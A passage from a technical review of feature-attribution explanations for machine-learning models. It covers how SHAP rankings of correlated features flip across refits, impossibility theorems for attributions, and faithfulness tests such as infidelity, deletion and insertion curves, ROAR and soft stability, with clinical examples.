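The assumption about opposite orders is easiest to justify when two features are interchangeable. Suppose that swapping urea and creatinine in every patient's record would not change the population's statistics, and that the training algorithm treats the two columns identically. Then any model that ranks urea higher has a counterpart, with the two features swapped, that ranks creatinine higher and predicts equally well. Excluding exact ties, each order occurs in half of all refits.

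Correlation between two features isn't enough to force a conflict between stability and faithfulness. Caraker and colleagues describe the conflict as inescapable for standard methods whenever features are collinear, but their argument also requires the features to be interchangeable. Their own data on 32,581 loans include a counterexample. The borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and their order of importance never changed.

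How credit is divided among correlated features also depends on the type of model. The lasso tends to keep one of two nearly identical features and give the other a coefficient of zero. In a random forest, the trees train independently, so differences in credit tend to even out. For boosted trees, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that fitting trees in sequence favors whichever feature the first tree happens to use. In their simulation of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9, one feature's share of the group's credit increased as a single boosted model grew. That share stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

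The size of this advantage is less certain than its direction. Under idealised assumptions, the favoured feature should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9. In simulations, trees used the favoured feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth.

### How often the order flips

The theorem needs only one dissenting model, so it applies equally to a pair that flips in half of all refits and to a pair that flips once in a million. A clinician would care a great deal about that difference. Caraker and colleagues therefore derived a formula for the flip rate. For each refitted model, subtract one feature's score from the other's. Let Δ be the average size of the gap between them and σ the standard deviation of the difference across models. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the proportion of models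 that reverse the average order is

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. This compares one model with the average order. Two independently refitted models disagree with each other at the higher rate 2*p*(1 − *p*). For example, if urea leads creatinine by 0.02 on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.02, then *p* = Φ(−1), or 16%, and two models disagree 27% of the time.

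Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with observed flip rates for 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets.

| Gap divided by noise (Δ/σ) | Pairs | Observed flip rate | Predicted flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
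| 3 or more | 113 | 0% | 0% |

The match is good once the gap reaches half the noise, but some agreement is likely because both columns come from the same fitted models. For the pairs below that point, about half of the total, the formula predicts more than twice as many flips as occurred. Features that many models never use could explain this, because two scores of zero count as a tie, not a flip. Caraker and colleagues call the formula conservative for this reason.

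Researchers have to check the assumption of a normal distribution. In the breast cancer data described below, a standard test found no clear departure from normality for 412 of 435 pairs. The assumption would be poor for the lasso, where a feature's score is often either zero or well above zero. Counting the share of refits that rank a pair in each order avoids the assumption.

### The Wisconsin breast cancer data

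The main medical example uses a public dataset of 569 breast tumour samples from Wisconsin. Its 30 features describe the size and shape of cell nuclei, and many of them, such as radius, perimeter and area, measure nearly the same thing. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models with XGBoost, computed SHAP values and called any of the 435 feature pairs unstable if its flip rate was above 10%.

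When only the random seed changed and the training and test patients stayed the same, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable. The highest flip rate was 0.51, which implies that the models were compared two at a time, because no more than half of them can depart from a majority order. By that measure, a pair is unstable if as few as three of 50 models disagree with the majority.

When each seed also came with a new division into training and test patients, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. Caraker and colleagues attribute the increase to the changing test patients, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of changing the training patients. In another comparison, they held the seed constant and trained each model on a different random 80% of the patients, which made 45 pairs unstable, while changing only the seed made 67 unstable. Without random sampling of patients or features during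 training, XGBoost gave the same ranking for every seed, so a test that varied only the seed would have found perfect stability.

The unstable pairs were highly correlated and similar in importance. The largest perimeters and the largest areas had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because their importance scores were far apart.

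Neural networks were much less stable, with 380 unstable pairs (87%) across 20 trained networks. To see how much of this came from the explainer, Caraker and colleagues kept one network fixed and ran KernelSHAP 20 times with different sets of 50 background rows. This produced 47 unstable pairs (11%), which fell to 18 (4%) with 200 rows. Most of the instability therefore came from training, and a faithful explainer would have had to reflect it.

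### The survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues measured how common such flips are by training 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they calculated the flip rate, which is the share of models that went against the majority order. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%. The proportion was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

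The survey counted a dataset as unstable if one correlated pair of features changed places in three of the 20 models, even if both features were near the bottom of the ranking. It did not measure how often the most important feature changes, although Caraker and colleagues introduce the result by writing that this happens in 68% of datasets. The counting rule also explains part of the effect of size, since a dataset with more features has more pairs that could change places.

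They also call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will miss some unstable pairs. But using only 20 models can also overstate instability. A pair that goes against the majority order in 5% of models in the long run will do so in three or more of 20 models about 7.5% of the time. Among 100 such pairs, seven or eight would reach that threshold by chance on average, and a single one is enough to count the dataset as unstable.

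A smaller survey of nine "healthcare-related" datasets found instability in six. One of the nine was about software defects and another was about the biodegradation of chemicals, so the result is weak evidence about clinical models.

### A significant gap does not settle one model's order

Researchers with 25 refitted models might test whether urea's average lead over creatinine is statistically significant. The usual statistic is

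$$Z=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

where *M* is the number of models, and a result is significant at the 5% level if *Z* is at least 1.96. Caraker and colleagues recommend this test and state that pairs with *Z* ≥ 1.96 have a flip rate of about 2.5% or less. Their own formula contradicts this. The flip rate depends on Δ/σ, which equals *Z*/√*M*, so with 25 models and *Z* = 1.96 it is Φ(−0.39), or about 35%.

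Suppose urea leads creatinine by 0.010 on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.0255 across the 25 models. The standard error of the average is 0.0255/5 = 0.0051, so *Z* = 1.96 and the lead is significant. Yet about a third of the models rank creatinine first, and the hospital's model could easily be one of them. Training more models would make the average more precise, but it would not make the hospital's model any more likely to rank urea first.

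| Models | Flip rate against the average order when *Z* = 1.96 | Two models disagree | *Z* needed for a 5% flip rate against the average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 31% | 3.7 |
| 25 | 35% | 45% | 8.2 |
| 100 | 42% | 49% | 16.5 |

A narrow confidence interval for a feature's average importance can cause the same confusion. To judge how reliable one model's ranking is, a reader needs the standard deviation across refits, or the percentage of refits in which urea came first.

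### Averaging over refitted models

If single rankings are unreliable, researchers can average the scores from many refitted models and rank the averages. The average of *M* independent scores has variance σ²/*M*, so the probability of ranking two features in the wrong order falls to Φ(−Δ√*M*/σ). In the example with urea and creatinine, this probability is 35% for a single model and 2.5% for the average of 25 models.

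Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). It trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, limiting each tree to 10% to 50% of the features so that different models are likely to use different members of a correlated group. It keeps the models that predict almost as well as the best one, selects up to 30 that differ most in the features they use, and averages their SHAP values. On the Wisconsin data, they report that agreement between repeated rankings rose from 0.376 for the usual single model to 0.925. Most of this gain came from averaging independent models, since retraining with different seeds and averaging, without the other steps, reached about 0.86.

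Ranking very similar features reliably requires averaging over many models, about 2.71σ²/Δ² of them to get the order wrong only 5% of the time. For the largest perimeters and largest areas in the Wisconsin data, Δ/σ was about 0.15, which gives 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report that the flip rate for this pair dropped from 45% with one model to 30% with averages of 25 and to zero with averages of 50. They had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 used the same models and could not vary. By the formula, new sets of 50 would still give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

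The average may also describe no model that anyone uses. Suppose half of the refitted models give urea a score of 0.20 and creatinine zero, and the other half do the reverse. The averages are 0.10 each, although no model divides the credit equally. If the hospital's model uses only urea, an error in the creatinine measurement would not affect its predictions, but the averaged explanation would suggest that it could. This mismatch is inherent in DASH, which replaces the deployed model's explanation but leaves the model unchanged. Caraker and colleagues accept that the average describes models of this kind in general. For finding faults in a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

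A hospital could remove the mismatch by also deploying the averaged model. Shapley values are linear, meaning that the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their values. So if a system averages the predictions of 25 models, its SHAP values are exactly the average of the models' signed SHAP values, provided every model uses the same background data and output scale. Global scores should be computed from these averaged values, because averaging the models' absolute scores would include credit that cancels out in the combined prediction.

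Caraker and colleagues disagree with an earlier proposal by Paillard and colleagues to explain one large ensemble, partly because a single boosted model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of all the methods they tested. This result is a good reason not to expect stability from a bigger boosted model, but it isn't evidence against explaining an average of independently trained models, because each tree in the boosted model depended on the ones before it.

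Averaging also leaves any bias in place. If every model's score for lactate is 0.15 too high, the expected squared error of the average is 0.15² + σ²/*M*, which never falls below 0.0225. The averaged ranking would then look more trustworthy without being more faithful. Evidence that averaging improves accuracy also depends on how accuracy is defined. In their simulations, Caraker and colleagues counted a score as accurate if it divided credit equally among correlated features, and they acknowledge that they chose this target and that it isn't uniquely correct.

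### A similar conflict for a single patient

The same kind of conflict can arise when the model stays fixed and the patient's values change slightly. Some users want a local attribution to show which change in their own values would alter a decision. Fokkema (2023) calls such attributions recourse sensitive and proves that, in general, no method producing a single attribution can be both recourse sensitive and robust to small changes in the input.

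For some models, no attribution can both change gradually with the input and always point to a change that would work. Suppose a model with one feature rules out a treatment whenever a measurement lies between 4 and 6, and a patient can change the measurement by at most 1.1. A patient at 4.1 can get the treatment only by lowering the measurement, so the attribution should be negative. At 5.9, only raising it works, so the attribution should be positive. If the attribution changes gradually between these points, it must be zero somewhere. A zero attribution gives the patient at that point no direction, although at least one change would work.

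Fokkema gives counterexamples for LIME and SHAP, among other methods, and suggests returning a set of attributions instead of just one. The patient in the middle could then see both options.

### What a complete and linear score can reveal

Caraker and colleagues' theorem concerns whether one ranking can represent the scores. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied what a user can infer about a model from the scores. Their main result covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up a neural network's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

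Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. For example, a doctor sees the attributions for a patient and has to decide whether a small rise in lactate would increase the model's predicted risk. As with a diagnostic test, the decision rule has a sensitivity and a specificity. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the predicted risk would increase, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it would not. Each is calculated for the model on which it is lowest. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "yes" at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Sensitivity and specificity always add up to 1 for random guessing, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule using only the attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

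Two simple models illustrate the proof. Each adds a contribution from lactate to contributions from other features, and the patient's lactate is 4.0. In model A, lactate contributes 0.30 at every level from 3.5 to 4.5. In model B, its contribution rises from 0.20 at 3.5 to 0.30 at 4.0 and 0.40 at 4.5. The models also differ outside this range, in a way that makes lactate's average contribution over the background patients 0.05 in both.

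For models that add up separate contributions, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its contribution for the patient minus its average contribution, so lactate gets 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 in both models. All the other scores match too, so the doctor sees identical explanations, even though a small rise in lactate increases the risk in model B and has no effect in model A. If the doctor sees these explanations and answers "yes" with probability *q* when asked whether a small rise increases the risk, the sensitivity is at most *q* and the specificity at most 1 − *q*.

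The construction assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with different behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks are. It also assumes that the baseline includes values away from the patient, where the compensating change can be made. We can then add a piece to the model that is zero near the patient but not elsewhere. By linearity, the scores for this piece are added to the old ones, and by completeness, they must reflect the piece's average over the baseline. The scores therefore change although the model's behaviour around the patient does not.

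Both explanations in the example are exact, so rerunning the explainer would give the same result. If half of the refitted models resembled A and half resembled B, a refitting check would find perfect agreement between their attributions for this patient, although their predictions would change differently as lactate rises.

This theorem proves that the scores are not guaranteed to show how the model behaves near the patient. Caraker and colleagues misread it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

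### How far the theorem reaches

This worst-case theorem shows that two models with the same explanation can behave differently, but it doesn't show that training on patient data often produces such pairs. The scores can still be informative. If a model ignores lactate, lactate's exact marginal Shapley value is always zero, so a nonzero value proves that the model uses lactate somewhere, though not necessarily near this patient's level. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores lactate, because lactate's contribution for a patient can happen to equal the average.

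Knowing more about the model also helps. If the doctor knows that the model is linear, that lactate averages 2.0 in the background data, and that a patient with a level of 4.0 has a score of 0.20, the doctor can calculate that each extra unit adds 0.20/2 = 0.10 to the predicted risk. The sign of the score can still mislead. A patient with a lactate of 1.0 would score −0.10, even though raising lactate increases the predicted risk.

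Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build this dependence on prior knowledge into their definition of an informative explanation, which is one that reduces the complexity of the set of models the user still considers plausible. By this standard, SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are not informative if it could be any differentiable function. The problem therefore extends beyond complete and linear methods. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, which involve restricting the possible models or modifying the explanation. A hospital can therefore make informative explanations possible by choosing a simpler type of model, but not by refitting the same type.

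Another reply, that completeness and linearity are only conventions, is fair for a general question such as "how important is lactate?" *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, argues that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But the model's predictions settle whether this patient's predicted risk would rise with a higher lactate level, regardless of the axioms. Switching to another method with the same axioms may not help much either, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

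### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the model and answering it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether small increases in lactate raise the patient's predicted risk, a researcher can raise lactate slightly in copies of the record and compare the predictions. In the example above, a single prediction at 4.3 would distinguish model A from model B, which no analysis of the SHAP values could do.

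The number of predictions needed depends on how widespread the behaviour is. Suppose the researcher alters several values at random within a small range and wants to know whether the predicted risk ever rises by more than five percentage points. If at least a tenth of the possible alterations cause such a rise, the chance that 30 randomly altered copies all miss it is at most about 4%, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. If only one alteration in a thousand causes it, keeping the chance of a miss that low takes more than 3,000 copies. Most clinical models can still process that many quickly, because they compute a prediction in a fraction of a second.

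Querying works only for questions that the user can state precisely, and it doesn't reduce the model to a short list of reasons. The altered records can also be as implausible as those used to compute marginal Shapley values, for example if lactate rises while blood acidity stays the same. Deletion tests, which remove or replace the highest-ranked features and measure how much the prediction changes, have the same problem.

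## Testing attributions against the model's own predictions

The direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended can also test whether an existing explanation is faithful. A researcher changes some of the patient's values, runs the model again and checks whether the prediction changes as the attribution scores imply.

### Why adding up is not enough

The simplest test is whether the scores add up to the prediction minus the base value. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, calls any difference the "additivity gap". Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, used a similar measure for random forests on four public health datasets. They rebuilt each predicted probability from the explanation and subtracted the error from 1. LIME scored between 0.79 and 0.89. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, scored 1.000, which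 they call expected because its formula guarantees the sum.

A gap between the sum of the scores and the model's change in output from baseline can reveal a programming error, such as comparing scores in log-odds with a prediction in probabilities. But a gap of zero doesn't show that the total is divided correctly among the features. Take the model *f* = 2*a* + *b* and a patient with *a* = *b* = 1, where the baseline for both features is 0. The output is 3, compared with 0 at baseline. An explanation that gives *a* a score of 2 and *b* a score of 1 adds up to 3, and so does one that gives them 1 and 2. Setting *a* to 0 lowers the output by 2, which matches only the first explanation.

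An explainer that mixed up the two column labels would produce the second explanation. It would make the same mistake in every fold, so a refitting check would show perfect agreement and the additivity gap would be zero every time.

### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of a change:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

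Here *I* is the amount subtracted from each of the patient's values, and φᵀ*I* is the fall in output that the scores imply. A lower result from the formula is better. The formula treats each score as an effect per unit, whereas a SHAP score is the effect of a feature's whole distance from the baseline. A researcher therefore has to divide each SHAP score by that distance first, unless the distance is 1, as it is here.

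| Change | Actual fall | Fall implied by (2, 1) | Fall implied by (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set *a* to 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Set *b* to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Set both to 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the test sets either *a* or *b* to 0 with equal probability, the correct explanation has an infidelity of 0 and the wrong one has (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. If the test is equally likely to set *a*, *b* or both to 0, the wrong one's infidelity falls to 2/3. If the test always sets both to 0, as the additivity check does, both explanations have an infidelity of 0.

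The result depends on which changes the researcher tries. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing explainers minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of change. An explainer has an advantage when the test uses the kind of change for which it minimises infidelity, so a comparison of explainers should use the changes that matter to the people who will read the explanation.

### Deletion, insertion and short lists

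Most medical studies test the ranking instead of the exact scores. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces the highest-ranked feature with a neutral value, then the two highest, and so on, recording the prediction each time. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should fall quickly. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

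where *s(x)* is the model's output for the patient, *S_k* is the set of the *k* highest-ranked features, and the backslash means that the researcher has replaced them. Suppose a patient's risk of sepsis is 0.80 and falls to 0.50 without lactate, 0.40 without lactate and age, and 0.30 without pulse rate as well. The falls are 0, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, so the AOPC is 0.30. Other studies report the area under the curve (deletion AUC), for which lower is better.

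An insertion test instead starts with every feature replaced and restores them in order of rank, so a faithful ranking should give a high area under the curve (AUC). *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* ran both tests in twenty steps on photographs of the retina. For deletion, it replaced pixels with the retina's average colour, and for insertion it started from a heavily blurred copy. A model that starts at a probability of 0.60 will have a lower deletion curve than one that starts at 0.95, even if its explanation is no better, so the study also subtracted the deletion AUC from each model's starting probability.

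Two related measures judge a short list of features, *R*, such as the three reasons on a doctor's screen:

$$\text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness (COMP) is how much the model's output falls when the researcher replaces the listed features. Sufficiency (SUFF) is how much it falls when the researcher keeps only those features. A good list has high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, a low sufficiency score. In the sepsis example, replacing lactate and age lowers the predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.40, so their comprehensiveness is 0.40. If keeping only those two gives a predicted risk of 0.70, their sufficiency is 0.10.

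All of these results need to be compared with results for features in random order. For *f* = 2*a* + *b*, deleting the top feature of the wrong explanation lowers the output by 1, while deleting a feature at random lowers it by 1.5 on average. The wrong ranking therefore does worse than chance, but without the comparison, the drop of 1 might look like support for it.

*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), a study of Swedish cancer patients, included this comparison. It masked features from most to least important according to SHAP, in the reverse order, and at random. For breast cancer, the curves for the first two orders stayed close together throughout, so masking the supposedly least important features first had about the same effect as masking the most important first. The study concludes that all its plots confirm at least moderate faithfulness, but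 the breast cancer plot does not.

Even without a random-order baseline, comparing the deletion and insertion areas can still suggest whether an attribution does better than a random order. If deletion and insertion use the same replacement values, a random order gives equal areas on average, because keeping a random 30% of an image is the same as deleting a random 70%. In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, the insertion AUC for glaucoma was well above the deletion AUC (0.446 against 0.331). For cataract it was slightly below (0.618 against 0.640), about what one would expect from a random order. Both results are uncertain because they come from only five images per class.

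### Patients who could not exist

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, a racing pulse, acidic blood and a high lactate. A deletion test that replaces only the lactate with a normal value leaves every other sign of shock in place. The training data may contain no patient with this combination, so the model's prediction depends on how it extrapolates. As *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out, the output may change simply because the altered input is unlike the training data.

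*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this problem in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effect of the changes ("agreement"), and the model must be able to handle the changed inputs properly ("validity"). For masking, validity means that the model was trained on masked inputs. A clinical model trained on incomplete records partly meets this condition, since the researcher can mark lactate as missing. However, a missing lactate test may suggest that no doctor was worried, and the model may have learnt this association.

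Every replacement value has a drawback. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* replaced features with their training averages, although 43 of its 47 features were yes-or-no indicators that never take an average value. A patient record has the same problem if the replacement for sex is 0.47. Values borrowed from other patients are each possible, but their combination with the rest of the record may be impossible. Borrowing only from similar patients gives more realistic combinations. However, patients with every other sign of shock usually have a high lactate too, so the replacement would be close to the original and the prediction would hardly fall even if the model relied heavily on lactate.

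*A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) reports that setting the 15% of inputs with the highest attributions to zero cut the model's AUC by 63.5% on an epilepsy dataset. Even if the AUC started at a perfect 1, it would have fallen to about 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from a model with no information. The masked inputs therefore misled the model, beyond just giving it less information. This can happen if masking removes the evidence for each prediction and leaves the evidence against it, as it should when the attributions are faithful. It can also happen if the zeros themselves act as a signal to the model, and the fall in AUC alone doesn't show which occurred.

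### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to address the problem of unrealistic inputs. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked features in every training and test case, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has seen altered cases in training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Training is partly random, so the paper reports five runs for each explainer and each amount removed. On artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the procedure reached the informative features.

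But retraining produces different models from the one the explanation described. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR is therefore more an indicator of whether an explainer finds the key features in the dataset. An experiment in *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease* illustrates the difference, although its purpose was to check the stability of a ranking. Estimated kidney filtration rate (eGFR) ranked first in three of the paper's models. When the researchers removed eGFR and retrained the models, blood creatinine ranked first in all three. Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, so the retrained models could recover much of the lost information.

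ROAR can therefore fail to separate a correct explanation from an incorrect one. Suppose a model puts all its weight on one of two nearly identical columns. One explanation names that column, and the other names the copy, which the model ignores. Whichever column is removed, a retrained model can use the other, so accuracy stays the same and both explanations score the same. A deletion test on the original model would distinguish them. The 2018 benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant features are removed.

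For images, ROAR also tends to give better scores to blurry maps, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found the same bias in a later variant. A similar effect appeared in the 2021 study of predictive information, where Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the study's own method. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smooth maps were the reason, and the difference largely disappeared when they smoothed their own maps.

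A fall in accuracy after retraining is better evidence of disease relevance, although small samples weaken it. Shabanian, Pouladi and colleagues (2025), in *Paired-Sample and Pathway-Anchored MLOps Framework for Robust Transcriptomic Machine Learning*, removed the 20 most important features from models of gene activity and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by about 25%, which suggests that the other features could not fully replace those 20. But the two datasets had only 19 and 42 people, and the breast cancer test set had nine patients, so a single prediction changed accuracy on that set by 11 percentage points.

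The comparison with random removal needs repeating too. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that predict students' answers, found almost perfect agreement between folds, with rank correlations of 0.998 and 0.993 on two datasets. On the first dataset, removing the top feature and retraining lowered the AUC by 0.034 more than removing a random feature and retraining. But the result of random removal varied with a standard deviation of 0.018 over ten draws, so the faithfulness result was much less certain than the agreement between folds might suggest.

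### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict each other even for a single prediction. Their example has four features and a model whose output never falls when a feature is added. Rescaled to probabilities, the output is 1.00 with all four features present. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

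| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. Explanation A scores best on infidelity, which here measures only how well an explanation matches the effect of removing each feature by itself. Features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other, so removing either one alone lowers the probability by at most 0.10, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. Explanation C scores best on comprehensiveness because those are its top two features. Explanation B scores best on sufficiency because its top two features are the pair that keeps the probability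 highest when the other two are removed.

Measures of attribution quality can also disagree on real scans. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* compared attribution maps from different layers of a network that classifies brain tumours. Layer 4 had the best deletion AUC, layer 1 had the best insertion AUC, and layer 2 had the largest average fall in confidence when the researchers masked the 10% of the image with the highest attributions. Researchers who reported only one of these measures could have recommended any of the three layers.

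Shanklin and colleagues argue that an attribution list could mean that the prediction depends on the listed features, that those features are enough to support it, or that the scores predict the effect of each change. They therefore do not treat one criterion as correct and the others as poor approximations to it. The intended meaning has to be specified before anyone can test it, and the choice should depend on how people will use the explanation.

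Their case study is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the main reasons. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should help the applicant see where it fell short. Comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified suits both purposes. A method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo allows this comparison, but their example used a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

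The choice of Shapley values was harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would remove the full 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give no reason to check it.

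The right test for a sepsis alert also depends on how doctors use the list of features. If they use it to catch wrongly entered values, researchers should replace one value at a time to see which correction would cancel the alert. If they use it to judge whether the alert rests on enough evidence, sufficiency is more relevant. Researchers should choose the criterion before they see the results, because otherwise they can report whichever one makes their explainer look best.

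### Soft stability

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" to mean something closer to sufficiency. Its measure, soft stability, keeps the model and the explanation fixed. The model is first given only the features listed in the explanation, and soft stability measures how often its prediction stays the same when a few others are added. In one example, the image patches that LIME selected were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

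The stability rate is

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'\sim\Delta_r(\alpha)}\bigl[f(x\odot\alpha')\cong f(x\odot\alpha)\bigr]$$

where α is the list of selected features, *x* ⊙ α is the input with everything else masked, Δ_r(α) contains every list that adds at most *r* features to α, and ≅ means that the predicted class is the same. Suppose a model has 12 features and the explanation lists three. There are 46 ways to add at most two of the other nine (one way to add none, nine to add one and 36 to add two). If six of these change the prediction, the rate is 40/46, or 87%.

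With more features, one can estimate the rate from random additions. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

of them. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability takes 738 runs of the model, however many features it has. In tests on images, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selections. For a language model, the explainers were harder to tell apart.

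The definition compares the enlarged list with the original list, not with the full patient record. A list could have a perfect rate even if the model, given only those features, predicts the wrong class every time. Listing every feature also gives a perfect rate, because nothing is left to add. The rate is therefore informative only for short lists whose features reproduce the original prediction. It does not show whether a refitted model would have the same explanation.

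### Medical studies that report both kinds of check

In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) ran faithfulness and stability tests on one fixed model, which used if-then rules to predict arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer from 79 attributes. For each of 3,670 patients, they replaced up to ten attributes with values from ten other patients. They compared SHAP and LIME with two rankings taken from the rules. One ranked attributes by how often they appeared in the rules that applied to the patient, and the other used a weighted version of that count.

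| Ranking | AOPC over ten attributes | Correlation with single-attribute effects | Jaccard index of top ten between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.378 | 0.336 | 0.433 |
| Rule count | 0.299 | 0.169 | 1 (no random step) |
| Weighted rule count | 0.259 | 0.153 | 1 (no random step) |
| LIME | 0.225 | 0.251 | 0.671 |
| Random order | 0.039 | – | – |

SHAP was the most faithful to the model by both measures but the least stable, so choosing an explainer by stability alone would have ruled it out. Two runs of SHAP shared about six of their top ten attributes, compared with about eight for LIME.

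LIME was stable partly because it highlighted mostly the same attributes for nearly every patient. Four attributes were among its top five for more than 99% of patients, and two of these only recorded that information was missing. LIME's rank also differed between the two faithfulness criteria. It came last on AOPC but second on the correlation with single-attribute effects.

The stability comparison wasn't quite equal, because SHAP drew a new background of only 30 patients for each run, while LIME changed only its random samples. Umbrico and colleagues also averaged five runs before testing the faithfulness of SHAP and LIME, so 0.378 describes the averaged explanation, and a single run might do worse. They expected SHAP to do best on the deletion test because it is defined by changes in output when features change. The patients came from the group used to develop the model, and the researchers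 didn't refit it, so the results don't measure how the explanations would vary with other training patients.

A second study, *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection*, uses LIME to explain a model that detects attacks on hospital networks. LIME's top three features were almost identical between runs, with a Jaccard index of 0.972. Replacing its top feature lowered the predicted probability by 0.382, compared with 0.091 for a random feature, so the ranking identified a feature that the model used. But LIME's linear model accounted for only 33% of the variation in the original model's local predictions, so its coefficients poorly predicted how changing a feature would affect the model's output.

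Other studies report both kinds of figure, but the figures are hard to combine. *Automated leukemia detection from microscopic images using deep transfer learning* gives insertion AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78, deletion AUCs of 0.18 to 0.21 and Jaccard indices of 0.77 to 0.82. However, the Jaccard indices are for repeated runs of LIME and the average drop in confidence is for Grad-CAM, so LIME's stability cannot count as support for Grad-CAM.

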